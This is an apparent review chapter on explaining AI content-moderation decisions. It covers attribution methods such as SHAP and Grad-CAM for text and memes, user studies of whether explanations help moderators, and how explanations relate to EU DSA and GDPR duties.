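*SurgXBench* (2025), a benchmark for surgical images, applies Grad-CAM to a model that writes text about images. It picks one token of the answer and computes the gradient of that token's logit with respect to the image patches' activations in the language model's last layer. The remaining steps are the same as in standard Grad-CAM. For moderation, the token would be "Yes". As with vision transformers, the software must take the activations before the layer mixes its tokens, or every gradient will be zero.

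According to the benchmark's own description, such a heatmap may indicate where the model focuses but does not fully capture its reasoning. *GLIMPSE* (2025) adds that gradients often fade or fluctuate across the many layers of these models, which leaves the heatmaps fragmented and less faithful. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) points out that gradient methods are hard to apply to models that process an image at several resolutions or through several image networks, as many do.

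*Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the term "multimodal hate" for memes whose harm lies only in the combination of picture and caption. For these memes, even a perfect heatmap of the picture would miss part of the explanation. Suppose a photograph of a refugee family has the caption "Rubbish collection is on Monday", and the model gives the meme a 0.85 probability of being hateful, but only 0.05 if the picture, the caption or both are missing. The heatmap might highlight the family's faces. Although the gradient depends on the caption, the heatmap doesn't show that the same faces would be harmless with a different caption.

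SHAP gives the picture and the caption 0.40 each, as it would for a meme in which a hate emblem and a slur each added 0.40 independently. The interaction between the two parts separates these cases:

v(both) − v(picture) − v(caption) + v(neither)

For the refugee meme this is 0.80, and for the other meme it is zero.

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) estimates this quantity for every pair of an image patch and a word, averaging over random selections of the other patches and words. It needs only the model's scores, so it also works on closed models. The number of evaluations grows with the product of selections, patches and words. With the paper's 128 selections and 49 patches, a 14-word caption would take roughly 88,000 evaluations.

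The tests of the method used question answering and image search, not memes. In one case, a model gave the colour of a white bottle cap as orange, and the explanation showed strong positive interactions with colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge. Positive interactions made up 62% of the total for this wrong answer but only 41% for a correct answer about two dogs, so a high share does not show that the model combined picture and text correctly.

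Attention weights can also link words to image regions, but researchers can easily select the weights that show the clearest links. For a meme that used "dishwasher" as a slur, Hee and colleagues found that part of the word was linked to seven regions containing a woman. They had chosen the four sets of attention weights that best showed such links, so their visualization illustrates a possible connection but does not measure how much that connection affected the score.

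Aggarwal and colleagues found that a meme classifier's reliance on text can change a lot with little effect on its performance. When they trained the classifiers on memes with an added description of the picture, the text's share of the Shapley total fell from 83% to 52%, while the F1 score fell by about 0.02.

### What a written rationale can get wrong

A written rationale could explain that the caption equates the family with rubbish and name the rule this breaks. But the model may write a reason the policy does not support. Bao and colleagues asked three models directly about protest photographs with violence scores of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-VL classified 82% as violent, MiniCPM-V 58% and LLaVA 46%. The models' stated reason was that ordinary protests are easily associated with conflict, which would not justify removing the photograph of the street march.

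An unfounded justification can still be faithful to how the models decided, if they did associate protests with violence. To find out, someone would have to edit the photographs, for example by removing the placards but keeping the crowd, and see whether the verdict changed.

VModA reduces such speculation by specifying the rule and the type of image. It also collects ten answers about each image from the model. A second language model discards refusals and irrelevant answers, decides whether the image breaks the rule, and writes a justification. This justification may be clearer than any of the ten answers, but the second model writes it without access to the image.

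*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) compared the written reasoning of image-and-text models with the image and found that the reasoning was a rationalisation after the fact, favouring compliance with the prompt over visual evidence. The paper computes heatmaps for individual words of the answer without using gradients. If the heatmap for "car" is dim everywhere, the model probably produced the word from language patterns rather than from the image. The paper treats a mismatch between the heatmap and the object's location as "definitive proof" of unfaithful reasoning, but that is too strong because the heatmap is an estimate and may be wrong.

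### Explaining before detecting

Some systems require the model to write an explanation before it decides whether a meme is hateful. Two studies found that this can make its decisions worse. Both used the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, trained on three collections of memes. Mei and colleagues report macro-F1, and *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy, both in percent.

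| | Hateful Memes | Misogynistic memes | LGBTQ+ memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, verdict only | 71.9 | 77.9 | 74.3 |
| Mei and colleagues, explanation first | 62.3 | 69.2 | 63.2 |
| Xu and colleagues, verdict only | 72.2 | 77.5 | 74.4 |
| Xu and colleagues, explanation first | 67.0 | 69.7 | 66.9 |

In the first study, the model was trained only to output labels but had to generate explanations at test time, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar task. Xu and colleagues trained their model on explanations, and it still lost 5 to 8 points. They attribute the loss to interference between learning to explain and learning to decide. The effect also depends on the model and the data. Without any training, a version with 7 billion parameters gained 6 points on Hateful Memes by explaining first but lost 6 on the LGBTQ+ memes.

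Better training can reverse the loss. Mei and colleagues first taught the 7-billion-parameter model the categories in a policy manual. They then used reinforcement learning, first on attack types and targets and then on simple verdicts, and rewarded the model for being confident when it was right. The model scored 81.1, 82.3 and 78.7 on the three collections, about one point above the best earlier system that gave only verdicts.

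These explanations were also more coherent. Human raters judged that they supported the verdict in every case, compared with 96% of cases for a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But an explanation can support a verdict without mentioning the feature that led the model to that verdict, so this test does not show that the explanations are faithful.

Xu and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by training the model to explain and to give verdicts separately. Their 3-billion-parameter model first learned to write background explanations, then learned to give short verdicts, and reached 80.2%, 78.7% and 75.7%. Because the model no longer has to write an explanation before giving a verdict, the two may rest on different evidence. The training explanations also came from a model that had already seen the correct label, so they were justifications of known answers.

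*Demystifying Hateful Content* (Hee and Lee, 2025) describes a design that makes the rationale's influence easier to measure. One model writes the rationale, an interpretation of the meme, without knowing the label. Separate encoders then turn the rationale and the meme into lists of numbers, and a final layer combines them. Hee and Lee encode the meme as well because rationales can be misleading. If the final layer is linear, as their formula indicates, the logit is the sum of one part from the rationale, one part from the meme and a constant. A platform could show both parts, which would make it easy to spot a rationale that contributed almost nothing.

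### Matching the explanation to the system

Sun argues that no single form of explanation is enough for every task. When a language model answers with one token, deleting tokens one at a time is the best method to try first, because measuring how each deletion changes the verdict on a 100-token post takes 101 calls. Hiding the cited rule takes one more. A method such as ProxySPEX becomes worthwhile when the verdict on a disputed post depends on several words together, though none of the tests above used it on a moderation decision.

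For memes, a platform could call the model on four versions: the original, one with a harmless picture, one with a harmless caption, and one with both replaced. Comparing the four results measures the interaction between picture and caption, which a heatmap leaves out.

A written rationale is the most suitable explanation for systems that reason before deciding, because it can name the rule and the context. A platform can check the rationale by editing the fact it cites. If the rationale for removing the refugee meme cites the word "rubbish", changing the caption to "Piano lessons are on Monday" should change the verdict. If the verdict is still "Yes" but with a different reason, the first rationale did not identify what the verdict depended on.

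## Do these explanations help moderators decide?

Faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model, so they don't show whether it helps a moderator decide. To find that out, researchers have to show people posts with and without the explanation and compare their decisions. Researchers have run several such experiments on text, mostly with students or online workers. Experiments with professional moderators are rare.

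### Agreement with a SHAP dashboard

The closest test of SHAP is a small study by Geleta, Eckelt and colleagues (2023), *Exploring Intensities of Hate Speech on Social Media*. They built a dashboard for moderators and tried it with 40 volunteers, 34 of them students and none of them professional moderators. The dashboard colours the words of a post by SHAP value, ranks the most influential words, shows how confident the model is and lists similar posts.

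Each volunteer saw posts with a suggested label and accepted or changed it. Depending on the group, the label came from a person, from a model, from a person who had revised the model's label, or from a model whose output the dashboard explained. Agreement with the suggested label was highest in the dashboard group for German and in the group shown revised labels for English, at 76% in both cases. Geleta and colleagues conclude from the German result that explanations improve moderators' decisions.

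The agreement rate doesn't show how often the volunteers judged posts correctly, however, because the models made mistakes. The German model was right about 68% of its test posts and the English one about 72%. Suppose the German volunteers chose only between "hate" and "no hate" for 100 posts, 68 of them correctly labelled, and accepted the model's label for 76. At least 8 of the labels they accepted must have been wrong. If they accepted exactly 8 wrong labels and all 68 correct ones, they judged 92 posts correctly, but if they accepted all 32 wrong labels and rejected 24 correct ones, they judged only 44 correctly.

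The groups also saw labels of different quality, so people may have agreed more with the revised labels simply because those were better. The paper reports ten participants per group in each language, which adds up to 80 people, more than the number of volunteers. Either the volunteers took part twice or the groups were smaller than stated. If a group had only five people, one person could change the ranking.

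To measure reliance on a model, researchers need to know what a person would have decided alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore compares people's judgements before and after they see the model's advice:

| First judgement | Model's advice | Person keeps the judgement | Person adopts the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

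If someone's first judgement already matches the advice, their final decision doesn't show whether they relied on it. Many experiments skip the first judgement and count any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, a looser definition given in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Geleta and colleagues collected no first judgements, so we can't tell which volunteers the dashboard persuaded and which already agreed with the label.

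### Highlighted words and missed toxicity

*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) measured accuracy directly and with far more people. First, 108 online workers rated comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Another 480 then predicted how many of those raters had called each comment toxic, choosing among four ranges from "small minority" to "large majority". Some participants saw a model's prediction, some saw red highlights on the words the model flagged as toxic, some saw both, and a control group saw only the comment.

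The highlights came from the model itself rather than from SHAP. The model first selects words and then computes its score from those words alone, so there is less doubt that the score depended on them. The researchers deliberately included many comments that the model got wrong, and it predicted the right range for only 37.5% of the comments in the study.

| Shown with the comment | Right range | Range too low | Range too high | Seconds per comment |
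|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Neither the prediction nor the highlights changed accuracy significantly. The prediction slowed people down by 1.7 seconds, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and adding highlights removed the delay.

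The highlights did change the kind of mistake people made. When shown without the model's prediction, they raised the share of answers that underestimated a comment's toxicity from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered the share that overestimated it. Carton and colleagues suspect that people concentrated on the red words and overlooked evidence elsewhere in the comment. The model highlighted little or nothing when it classified a comment as harmless, and participants questioned a missing highlight less readily than a red one. A platform moderator could similarly skim the unmarked half of a long post and miss a threat.

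Two simpler kinds of highlight produced much the same results. One marked only the most toxic passage, and the other marked words from a fixed list of toxic vocabulary, regardless of context. If a word list serves readers as well as an attribution method, a platform gains little from running a model on thousands of masked copies of each post to highlight words for moderators. The study is limited evidence about moderation because its workers were untrained, were guessing other people's opinions and had no policy to apply.

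### Highlights for writing rules

Word attributions may be better suited to helping people write rules for when to trust a model. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, asked 240 online workers to write keyword rules of this kind for a toxicity model. A rule might let the model report a comment only if it predicts "toxic" and the comment contains a certain insult. The researchers tried this because a version of their model had raised so many false alarms on a Reddit forum that the moderators asked them to shut it down.

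All participants could search for a word and read the comments that contained it. One group saw nothing from the model, a second saw its labels, and a third saw its labels and local explanations, which highlight the words that contributed to a single prediction. A fourth group saw all of this plus a global explanation, a list of the words that the model relied on most often across all comments.

The rules made the model's reports more precise. Participants with the global list wrote more rules per minute than those with labels alone, largely because they took words from the list. Local highlights influenced their word choice less.

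Copying words from such a list is risky when some of them lead the model to make mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues audited commercial services and found that "gay" was among the words that most often contributed to false alarms. A moderator who built a rule on that word would be relying on the model for comments it tends to get wrong. Lai and colleagues recommend more work on getting people to check how the suggested rules perform.

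### Speed, accuracy and preference at Snapchat

In the experiment by Calabrese and colleagues, 25 Snapchat moderators, none newly hired, each judged 2,400 posts for hate speech. They saw 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with the text of the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags marking passages by their role in the rule, as in the earlier example "immigrants are parasites". The researchers varied the order of the three conditions and rotated the blocks of posts among the conditions.

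The policy text had no measurable effect on speed. The estimated difference was 0.02 seconds per post, with a standard error of 0.32. The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the 18.14-second average. Over 1,000 posts, that adds up to about 22 minutes out of five hours.

Individual moderators varied widely around the average. With tags, 36% became significantly faster, 52% showed no significant change and 12% became slower. All the moderators who slowed down had seen the tagged posts first. Nearly half the group said the posts differed from their usual work, so some of them may have needed time to adjust.

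Neither kind of explanation significantly changed moderators' accuracy, even on harmless posts and posts with wrong explanations. The experiment therefore found no sign that the tags made moderators careless. However, accuracy was measured against crowdsourced labels, and a professional who disagrees with one may be right.

In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tags. 60% said they had used the tags consistently, compared with 8% for the policy text, which most had read only when in doubt. Moderators were also faster with the tags on average, but more than twice as many preferred the tags as worked significantly faster with them, so a preference survey alone would have overestimated how many moderators the tags made faster.

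This is the best evidence that explanations can help working moderators, but it is not evidence for SHAP, because the tags came from human annotators. The best model then available for producing such tags had an F1 score of only 53%, and the researchers feared that its mistakes would hide the value of correct explanations. They corrected some of the human tags by hand, then planted errors so that 10% of the posts were harmless but presented as violations and another 10% were real violations with a wrong explanation. Newer language models may tag posts much better, but the time saving could shrink if moderators had to check more of the tags.

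SHAP highlights words without tagging their role. The experiment did not test untagged highlights, so it is unknown how much of the 1.34 seconds came from marking the right words and how much from stating their role.

### Written explanations

A written explanation can state what a post only implies, which highlighted words cannot do. In *BiasX*, Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues (2023) tested such explanations on 454 online workers, who chose one of four actions, from "allow" to "block", for each of 30 posts. Ten posts were subtly toxic, ten looked toxic but were harmless, and ten were easy to judge.

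Explanations written by two of the researchers raised overall accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, with gains of 7.2 points on the subtly toxic posts and 7.7 points on the harmless posts that looked toxic. Explanations from GPT-3.5, a much older language model, raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by only 2.4 points, and 40% of those explanations were wrong.

One post was a joke implying that people in Alabama marry their relatives. GPT-3.5 described it as a harmless joke about two websites. Of the participants who read that explanation, 39.8% judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who had no explanation. A current model would make fewer such mistakes, but a fluent wrong explanation could still mislead people.

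The explanations added 4 to 5 seconds per post, whereas tags saved time at Snapchat. Naming only the targeted group, in one or two words, took about 4 seconds more and did not improve accuracy. Participants who saw only the group's name had to work out the implication themselves, and 56% of them called the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who had full explanations. A SHAP heatmap that highlights only an identity term gives the reader much the same clue.

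Fact-checking studies also show that people can like explanations that do not improve their decisions. In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of explanation on 406 people, including journalists. The participants found them useful and clear, but their performance did not improve consistently, and some became overconfident. The explanations in *Show me the evidence* (2026) quoted the relevant parts of the evidence and described how each affected the verdict. They did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation. The paper suggests that people can spot a flaw more easily when they can see the evidence, and warns that selective quotation could be highly persuasive.

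### One suggestion or several arguments

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) studied people who report posts to a platform. The researchers showed 450 people in Germany a feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal under German criminal law, and asked them to choose the provision an illegal post violated and write down their reasons.

One group worked without AI. The second had an assistant that suggested one provision with a short rationale, the conventional form of explanation. The third had an assistant that listed arguments for and against several provisions. The researchers set up the assistant to be right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

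| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the assistant was right, people decided faster with the single suggestion than with the list of arguments, though the difference was only borderline significant. The table does not show whether they were also faster than people working without AI. When the assistant was wrong, fewer than half of the people with the single suggestion found the right provision. People with the list did much better, even though the researchers had made the arguments for the wrong provision stronger.

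If the assistant is right with probability q, the expected accuracy is 0.867q + 0.460(1 − q) for the single suggestion and 0.820q + 0.740(1 − q) for the arguments. The two are equal when q is about 0.86. The single suggestion is therefore more accurate only if the assistant is right more often than that, and even then the advantage is doubtful because the difference between 86.7% and 82.0% was not statistically significant.

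Neither design improved the written reasons. Two trained raters scored them on coverage of the elements of the offence, depth of reasoning and consideration of proportionality, and found no reliable differences between the three groups. These scores don't establish whether the reasons would satisfy the law. People can evidently pick a better category without being able to explain their choice better, so a platform that wants good reasons from its moderators has to measure the quality of those reasons separately.

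### Overreliance on easy and hard decisions

In the reporting study, accuracy fell most when the assistant wrongly suggested a closely related provision, and least when its suggestion was legally irrelevant. People can reject an absurd suggestion using general knowledge, but to reject a plausible one they need to know the answer, or at least where to look for it.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested this idea with word highlights. In an online experiment, 200 people read short biographies and chose one of five professions, with a model's prediction displayed above the text. About half of them also saw highlights from LIME, the method that Kernel SHAP builds on. The researchers measured the difficulty of each biography by how much people disagreed about it without AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty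 is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

where 0.2 is the lowest possible share with five answers. A biography on which everyone agrees has a difficulty of 0, and one on which 52% agree has a difficulty of 0.6.

On easy biographies, people with highlights accepted the model's wrong predictions less often than people without them. This advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones, people with highlights accepted wrong predictions slightly more often. This is probably because people who already know the answer can see that the highlighted words don't support the prediction, while people who are unsure take relevant-looking words as confirmation.

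The statistical evidence is modest. The effect of the highlights varied significantly with difficulty for agreement with wrong predictions but not for accuracy, and the highlights had no significant effect within the easy, medium or hard group. Seeing a prediction made people more likely to give the model's wrong answer at every level of difficulty, with or without highlights.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues suggest that highlights could help people supervise easy, high-volume decisions, such as clear-cut moderation cases. With "kill" highlighted in "this workout will kill me", a moderator would see at once why the post was flagged. In harder cases, such as the sarcastic comment about Clinton or a slur that members of a group use among themselves, a highlighted word could reassure a moderator who ought to look for context.

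Platforms could adapt the difficulty measure to a choice between "keep" and "remove". With two answers, the lowest possible majority share is 0.5, so the formula becomes d = 2(1 − a). If five moderators judge a post independently, a four-to-one split gives a difficulty of 0.4 and a three-to-two split gives 0.8. Types of posts that regularly score high would be poor candidates for highlights.

### No direct test of Grad-CAM with image moderators

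No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether Grad-CAM heatmaps help people moderate images. The crowdworker studies in the paper that introduced Grad-CAM used everyday photographs and did not involve applying a moderation policy.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and similar displays for images. Of these studies, 57% used Grad-CAM. Most of the images showed everyday things. The specialist material was medical images, sonar images and chess positions.

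Of the 47 studies that compared a heatmap with no explanation, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can report several results. Benefits were less common when people judged the image than when they judged the AI, for example by predicting its answer. When people judged the image, heatmaps usually helped only if the AI was right.

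This pattern is discouraging for moderation because a moderator's review matters most when the classifier is wrong, and heatmaps seldom helped then. Müller also found that the choice of heatmap method made little difference. A moderator doesn't need a heatmap to see a rifle in the middle of a photograph. A heatmap might help more with the march photograph, because a moderator could easily overlook a small emblem in a crowd, though Grad-CAM's coarse grid would show only its approximate position.

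The closest evidence from professional moderators involves hints that mark moments in a video rather than regions of an image. In *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews*, Deodhar, Ma and colleagues (2022) gave reviewers at Google hints about where violations might be. The first version plotted the model's scores for several policies along the video's timeline, so that reviewers could jump to a peak. The second marked specific segments with the suspected policy, and reviewers could accept or reject each one. More experienced reviewers made the reference decisions.

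The first version improved the reviewers' decisions. It also cut review time by 14% for violating videos longer than 10 minutes and by 20% for those longer than 30. The second version improved decisions further. Reviews took 3% longer than with the first, but reviewers marked 24% more segments per video. They accepted only 35% of the suggested segments, which shows that a hint can be useful even if it is usually wrong, as long as checking it takes less time than searching the whole video.

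The hints were classifier scores that saved time by narrowing a long search. A single photograph has much less to search. Deodhar and colleagues also warn that automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, could lead moderators to overlook material where the model gives no hint. The missing highlights in Carton and colleagues' experiment carried the same risk.

### What a useful display would contain

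For posts that reach a moderator, the Snapchat experiment supports marking the relevant passages and labelling each with its role in the rule. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) similarly proposes that language models point reviewers to the relevant clause of the policy. Take the post "Anyone who calls immigrants parasites should be ashamed". A plain SHAP heatmap might colour only "immigrants" and "parasites", and the post would look like an attack. A more useful display, with invented scores, could contain the following:

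| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule in question | Ban on dehumanising comparisons |
| Target | "immigrants" |
| Comparison | "parasites" |
| Possible exception | Quoting abuse to condemn it ("should be ashamed") |
| Classifier score | 0.70 (sent for review above 0.60) |
| Score without "parasites" | 0.20 |

The exception gives the moderator a reason to keep the post, much as the list of arguments gave people in the reporting study a reason to reject a wrong suggestion. The last row comes from rerunning the classifier on an edited post. It shows that the score depends on one word, which SHAP values alone cannot guarantee. The system could still use SHAP in the background to choose which words to remove. The full set of word values is more useful to developers, but a moderator could open it on request.

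The display should keep unmarked text as readable as marked text, and it should not present passages without highlights as safe, for example with a green tick. If the model found no passage that fits the rule, a sentence saying so would be better than a blank heatmap, which makes the text look safe.

Easy and hard posts need different treatment. For clear-cut cases, the platform can show the tags and the score immediately. For the kinds of posts on which moderators often disagree, it could hide the model's suggestion until the moderator has recorded a first judgement, then show arguments on both sides. Carton and colleagues expect that asking for a first judgement might reduce bias towards the model but would take extra time. These first judgements would also provide the data needed to measure overreliance.

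For an image, an enlarged crop of the suspected emblem next to a reference picture would help a moderator more than a Grad-CAM heatmap over the banner, because the moderator could compare the emblem directly with the reference. The display should also show the score with the emblem painted out, as in the earlier masking test.

Looking at graphic images can also harm moderators. *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (Dang, Riedl and Lease, 2018) tested how much such an image can be blurred before reviewers can no longer identify it correctly. A display could start with the image blurred and let the moderator uncover one region at a time. A heatmap could suggest where to begin, but the moderator must be able to uncover the rest, since the classifier may have reacted to the wrong part.

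Blurring also affects how people rate heatmaps. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate systematic error with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022), participants rated the truthfulness and helpfulness of heatmaps on blurred photographs, then rated them again after seeing the sharp photographs. A platform could similarly ask moderators to rate heatmaps before and after they learn the right answer, because until they know it, they can only say whether a heatmap seems helpful.

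A platform would have to test any such display on its own staff. It could switch the display off for a random share of posts and, as Calabrese and colleagues did, mix in posts with known answers and wrong explanations. It should report time per post, wrongful removals, missed violations and moderators' preference separately, because a display can improve one and worsen another. If moderators accept 10% of the wrong labels without the display and 15% with it, the platform would need about 680 judgements of wrongly labelled posts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 25 moderators, that is about 27 judgements each per condition. These figures assume that the judgements are independent.

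## Can a heatmap or a list of word scores meet a legal duty to explain?

EU law gives people affected by moderation several rights to information. The most detailed are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data. An attribution can supply some of the facts these laws require, mainly which words or image regions raised a classifier's score, but it cannot show which rule a post broke or why that rule applies.

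### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The consolidated German text of the DSA, *Gesetz über digitale Dienste* (2022), lists two corrections, the later from November 2025, and no amendments. The table below follows the final English text from the Council of the European Union.

| Article | Who receives the information | What the platform has to provide | What an attribution can add |
|---|---|---|---|
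| 14 | All users | Terms that describe its moderation rules and tools, including algorithmic decisions | Nothing, because it concerns one post |
| 15 | The public | A yearly report with accuracy indicators and possible error rates for automated tools | Nothing directly |
| 16 | The person who reported a post | The decision, the ways to challenge it and any use of automation | Nothing, because the article does not require reasons |
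| 17 | The user whose post the platform restricted | A statement of reasons | Some of the facts |
| 20 | A user or reporter who complains | A reasoned decision, supervised by qualified staff | A lead for the reviewer |
| 21 | A user or reporter who goes to a certified dispute body | Good-faith cooperation with that body | Possible evidence |

Small companies are generally exempt from Articles 15, 20 and 21, but Article 17 applies to every service that hosts users' content. It covers removal, demotion, loss of payments and account suspension, whether the platform considers the post illegal or only a breach of its terms. It does not cover deceptive mass advertising, orders from authorities, or users for whom the platform has no electronic contact details. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, the largest platforms risk fines of up to 6% of their global annual turnover for breaking the DSA.

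The duty to give reasons begins no later than the day of the restriction, so a platform that wanted to include SHAP values would have to compute them for every restricted post. This would be expensive but possible. If TikTok's 153 million automated removals in one quarter had all been short comments, explaining them at 8 seconds each, as in the sentiment notebook, would have kept about 155 computers busy throughout the quarter. The expense is therefore a weaker objection to using SHAP than the content of its explanations.

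Attributions are more useful once a user complains, because the platform may not leave the outcome entirely to software. A reviewer who sees that one word produced most of the score knows to check that word in context. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge. If the complaint fails, a certified dispute body can review the case, normally within 90 days, but its decision does not bind the platform. The user can also go to court at any stage.

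### A removed comment and its statement of reasons

Suppose a platform removes the comment "Immigrants are parasites" without human review because its classifier gives it a probability of 0.97, above the removal threshold of 0.95. SHAP starts from a base value of 0.05 and assigns +0.23 to "immigrants", +0.03 to "are" and +0.66 to "parasites". The numbers are invented, but they add up to the classifier's score and look plausible. The table compares these word scores with a statement that covers each element of Article 17.

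| Required element | What the platform could write | SHAP output |
|---|---|---|
| Action, territory and duration | "We have permanently removed your comment in all countries." | Missing |
| Facts and circumstances | "Your comment says that immigrants are parasites. We found it in our own scan, without a user report." | Partial: marks the words, but not who is compared to what or how the platform found the comment |
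| Use of automation | "Software detected and removed the comment. No moderator read it." | Missing |
| Rule | "Hate speech policy, section on dehumanising comparisons." | Missing |
| Why the rule applies | "The policy protects immigrants, and calling people parasites dehumanises them. You were not quoting the comparison to condemn it." | Missing |
| Ways to appeal | "You can complain to us free of charge within six months, use a certified dispute body or go to court." | Missing |

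SHAP supplies part of one of the six required elements. The statement is complete without the score or the word values because neither is required. If the platform considered the comment illegal, it would have to cite the law and explain why the comment breaks it.

The missing explanation matters most when a removal is wrong. If a moderator mistakenly removed the earlier comment "Anyone who calls immigrants parasites should be ashamed", its SHAP heatmap might look much like the one for the real insult. But the user could point out in an appeal that the sentence "You were not quoting the comparison to condemn it" is plainly false.

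An attribution could still help staff state the facts behind a decision about a long post. Article 17 requires the information to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible. A user who is told only which policy their 2,000-word post broke has to guess which passage broke it. Staff could use SHAP to find candidate passages, then quote the one that breaks the rule.

For the photograph of the street march, a useful statement would say that the banner shows a named hate group's emblem and that the policy's exception for news reporting does not apply. A Grad-CAM heatmap could highlight the banner, but it would not identify the emblem, and it would look the same whether the photographer was a journalist or a member of the group.

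### Causes and legal grounds

Anything in the input that changes the score is a cause of it, but a legal ground is a fact that satisfies a condition in a rule. "Parasites" is both, because it raised the score and is the dehumanising comparison. A watermark in the corner of the march photograph could raise the score just as much, but it would not be a legal ground because no policy bans watermarks.

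Some grounds for a moderation decision can't appear in an attribution. SHAP divides the score among the words in the post, so it can't assign a value to the absence of a condemnation. It also can't assign a value to facts outside the model's input, such as an earlier post that makes clear whom an insult is aimed at. An explanation can come closer to legal grounds when a language model has the policy in its prompt, because masking a rule shows whether it affected the verdict, though not whether the model applied it correctly.

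Article 17 requires platforms to state the facts and circumstances "relied on in taking the decision", so attributions may have a role. Suppose a classifier removes a harmless comment because it contains the word "Muslim", and the platform's notice says that the comment insulted a religious group. A lawyer could argue that the platform relied on the word and that the notice is therefore inaccurate. The platform could reply that the relevant facts are what the comment says, regardless of how the software detected it. The article does not specify which reading is correct when no person made the decision.

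This question matters more when language models write the notices, a use that Sekwenz and colleagues mention. A fluent notice can include every required element without describing how the decision was made. SHAP could suggest which word to test, and rerunning the classifier with that word replaced could reveal a mismatch between the notice and the classifier's behavior. Having a person approve the notice may not be enough, since in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment a suggestion with a rationale did not improve the reasons people wrote.

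### When the GDPR applies

The GDPR can give users a further right when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), restricts such decisions, and Article 15 lets the person subject to one demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

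Whether an automatic removal meets these conditions is disputed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of Europe's data protection authorities, says in its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) that some removals could significantly affect users. The draft cites older guidance, under which a decision qualifies if it could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting impact, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. The EDPB accepted public comments on the draft until 31 October 2025.

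Google's *Response to the EDPB on the draft Guidelines 03/2025* (2025) objects that a broad reading could extend Article 22 to activities that lawmakers never meant it to cover, and that the DSA expressly authorises automated moderation. Bitkom (2025), a German industry association, argues that most proactive moderation decisions do not have the legal or similarly significant effects that Article 22 requires. That seems right for a single sarcastic comment about Clinton, but it is less convincing for the suspension of an account through which someone earns a living.

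A decision can still fall under Article 22 after a moderator approves it. According to the EDPB, it counts as solely automated if the human involvement is not meaningful or if the person "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation. A moderator who glances at the highlighted words and approves nearly every flag may therefore not change the decision's legal status. A record of how often moderators overrule the classifier would be better evidence that they really decide than the heatmaps on their screens.

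Article 22 also limits automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about religion or sexual orientation. Suppose a user writes "I'm gay and proud of it", and a platform automatically removes the comment. SHAP assigns most of the score to "gay", and replacing that word with "tall" brings the score below the threshold. If the removal falls under Article 22, the user could argue that the platform based it on data about their sexual orientation, and the replacement test would be stronger evidence for this than the SHAP score. An attribution still has more legal value here than in a statement of reasons, because the word that moved the score is the legally relevant fact.

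### What the Court decided in Dun & Bradstreet

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, after Dun & Bradstreet's software had rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but the score it sent her suggested very good credit.

The Vienna court's expert thought the customer needed her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that lead to the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The value for each factor resembles an attribution, but it would come from the scoring formula itself and would not be an estimate.

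The Court of Justice held that people can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data. A company must provide this even if its system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court did not make the expert's list a general requirement.

The explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", so its faithfulness is a legal matter. SHAP values computed on a newer version of the classifier, or on a simpler stand-in, would describe a different procedure. Even accurate values would leave out the decision threshold. If the system had also used the user's earlier violations, scores for the words in the post would omit them, although the explanation has to let people understand which of their personal data the system used.

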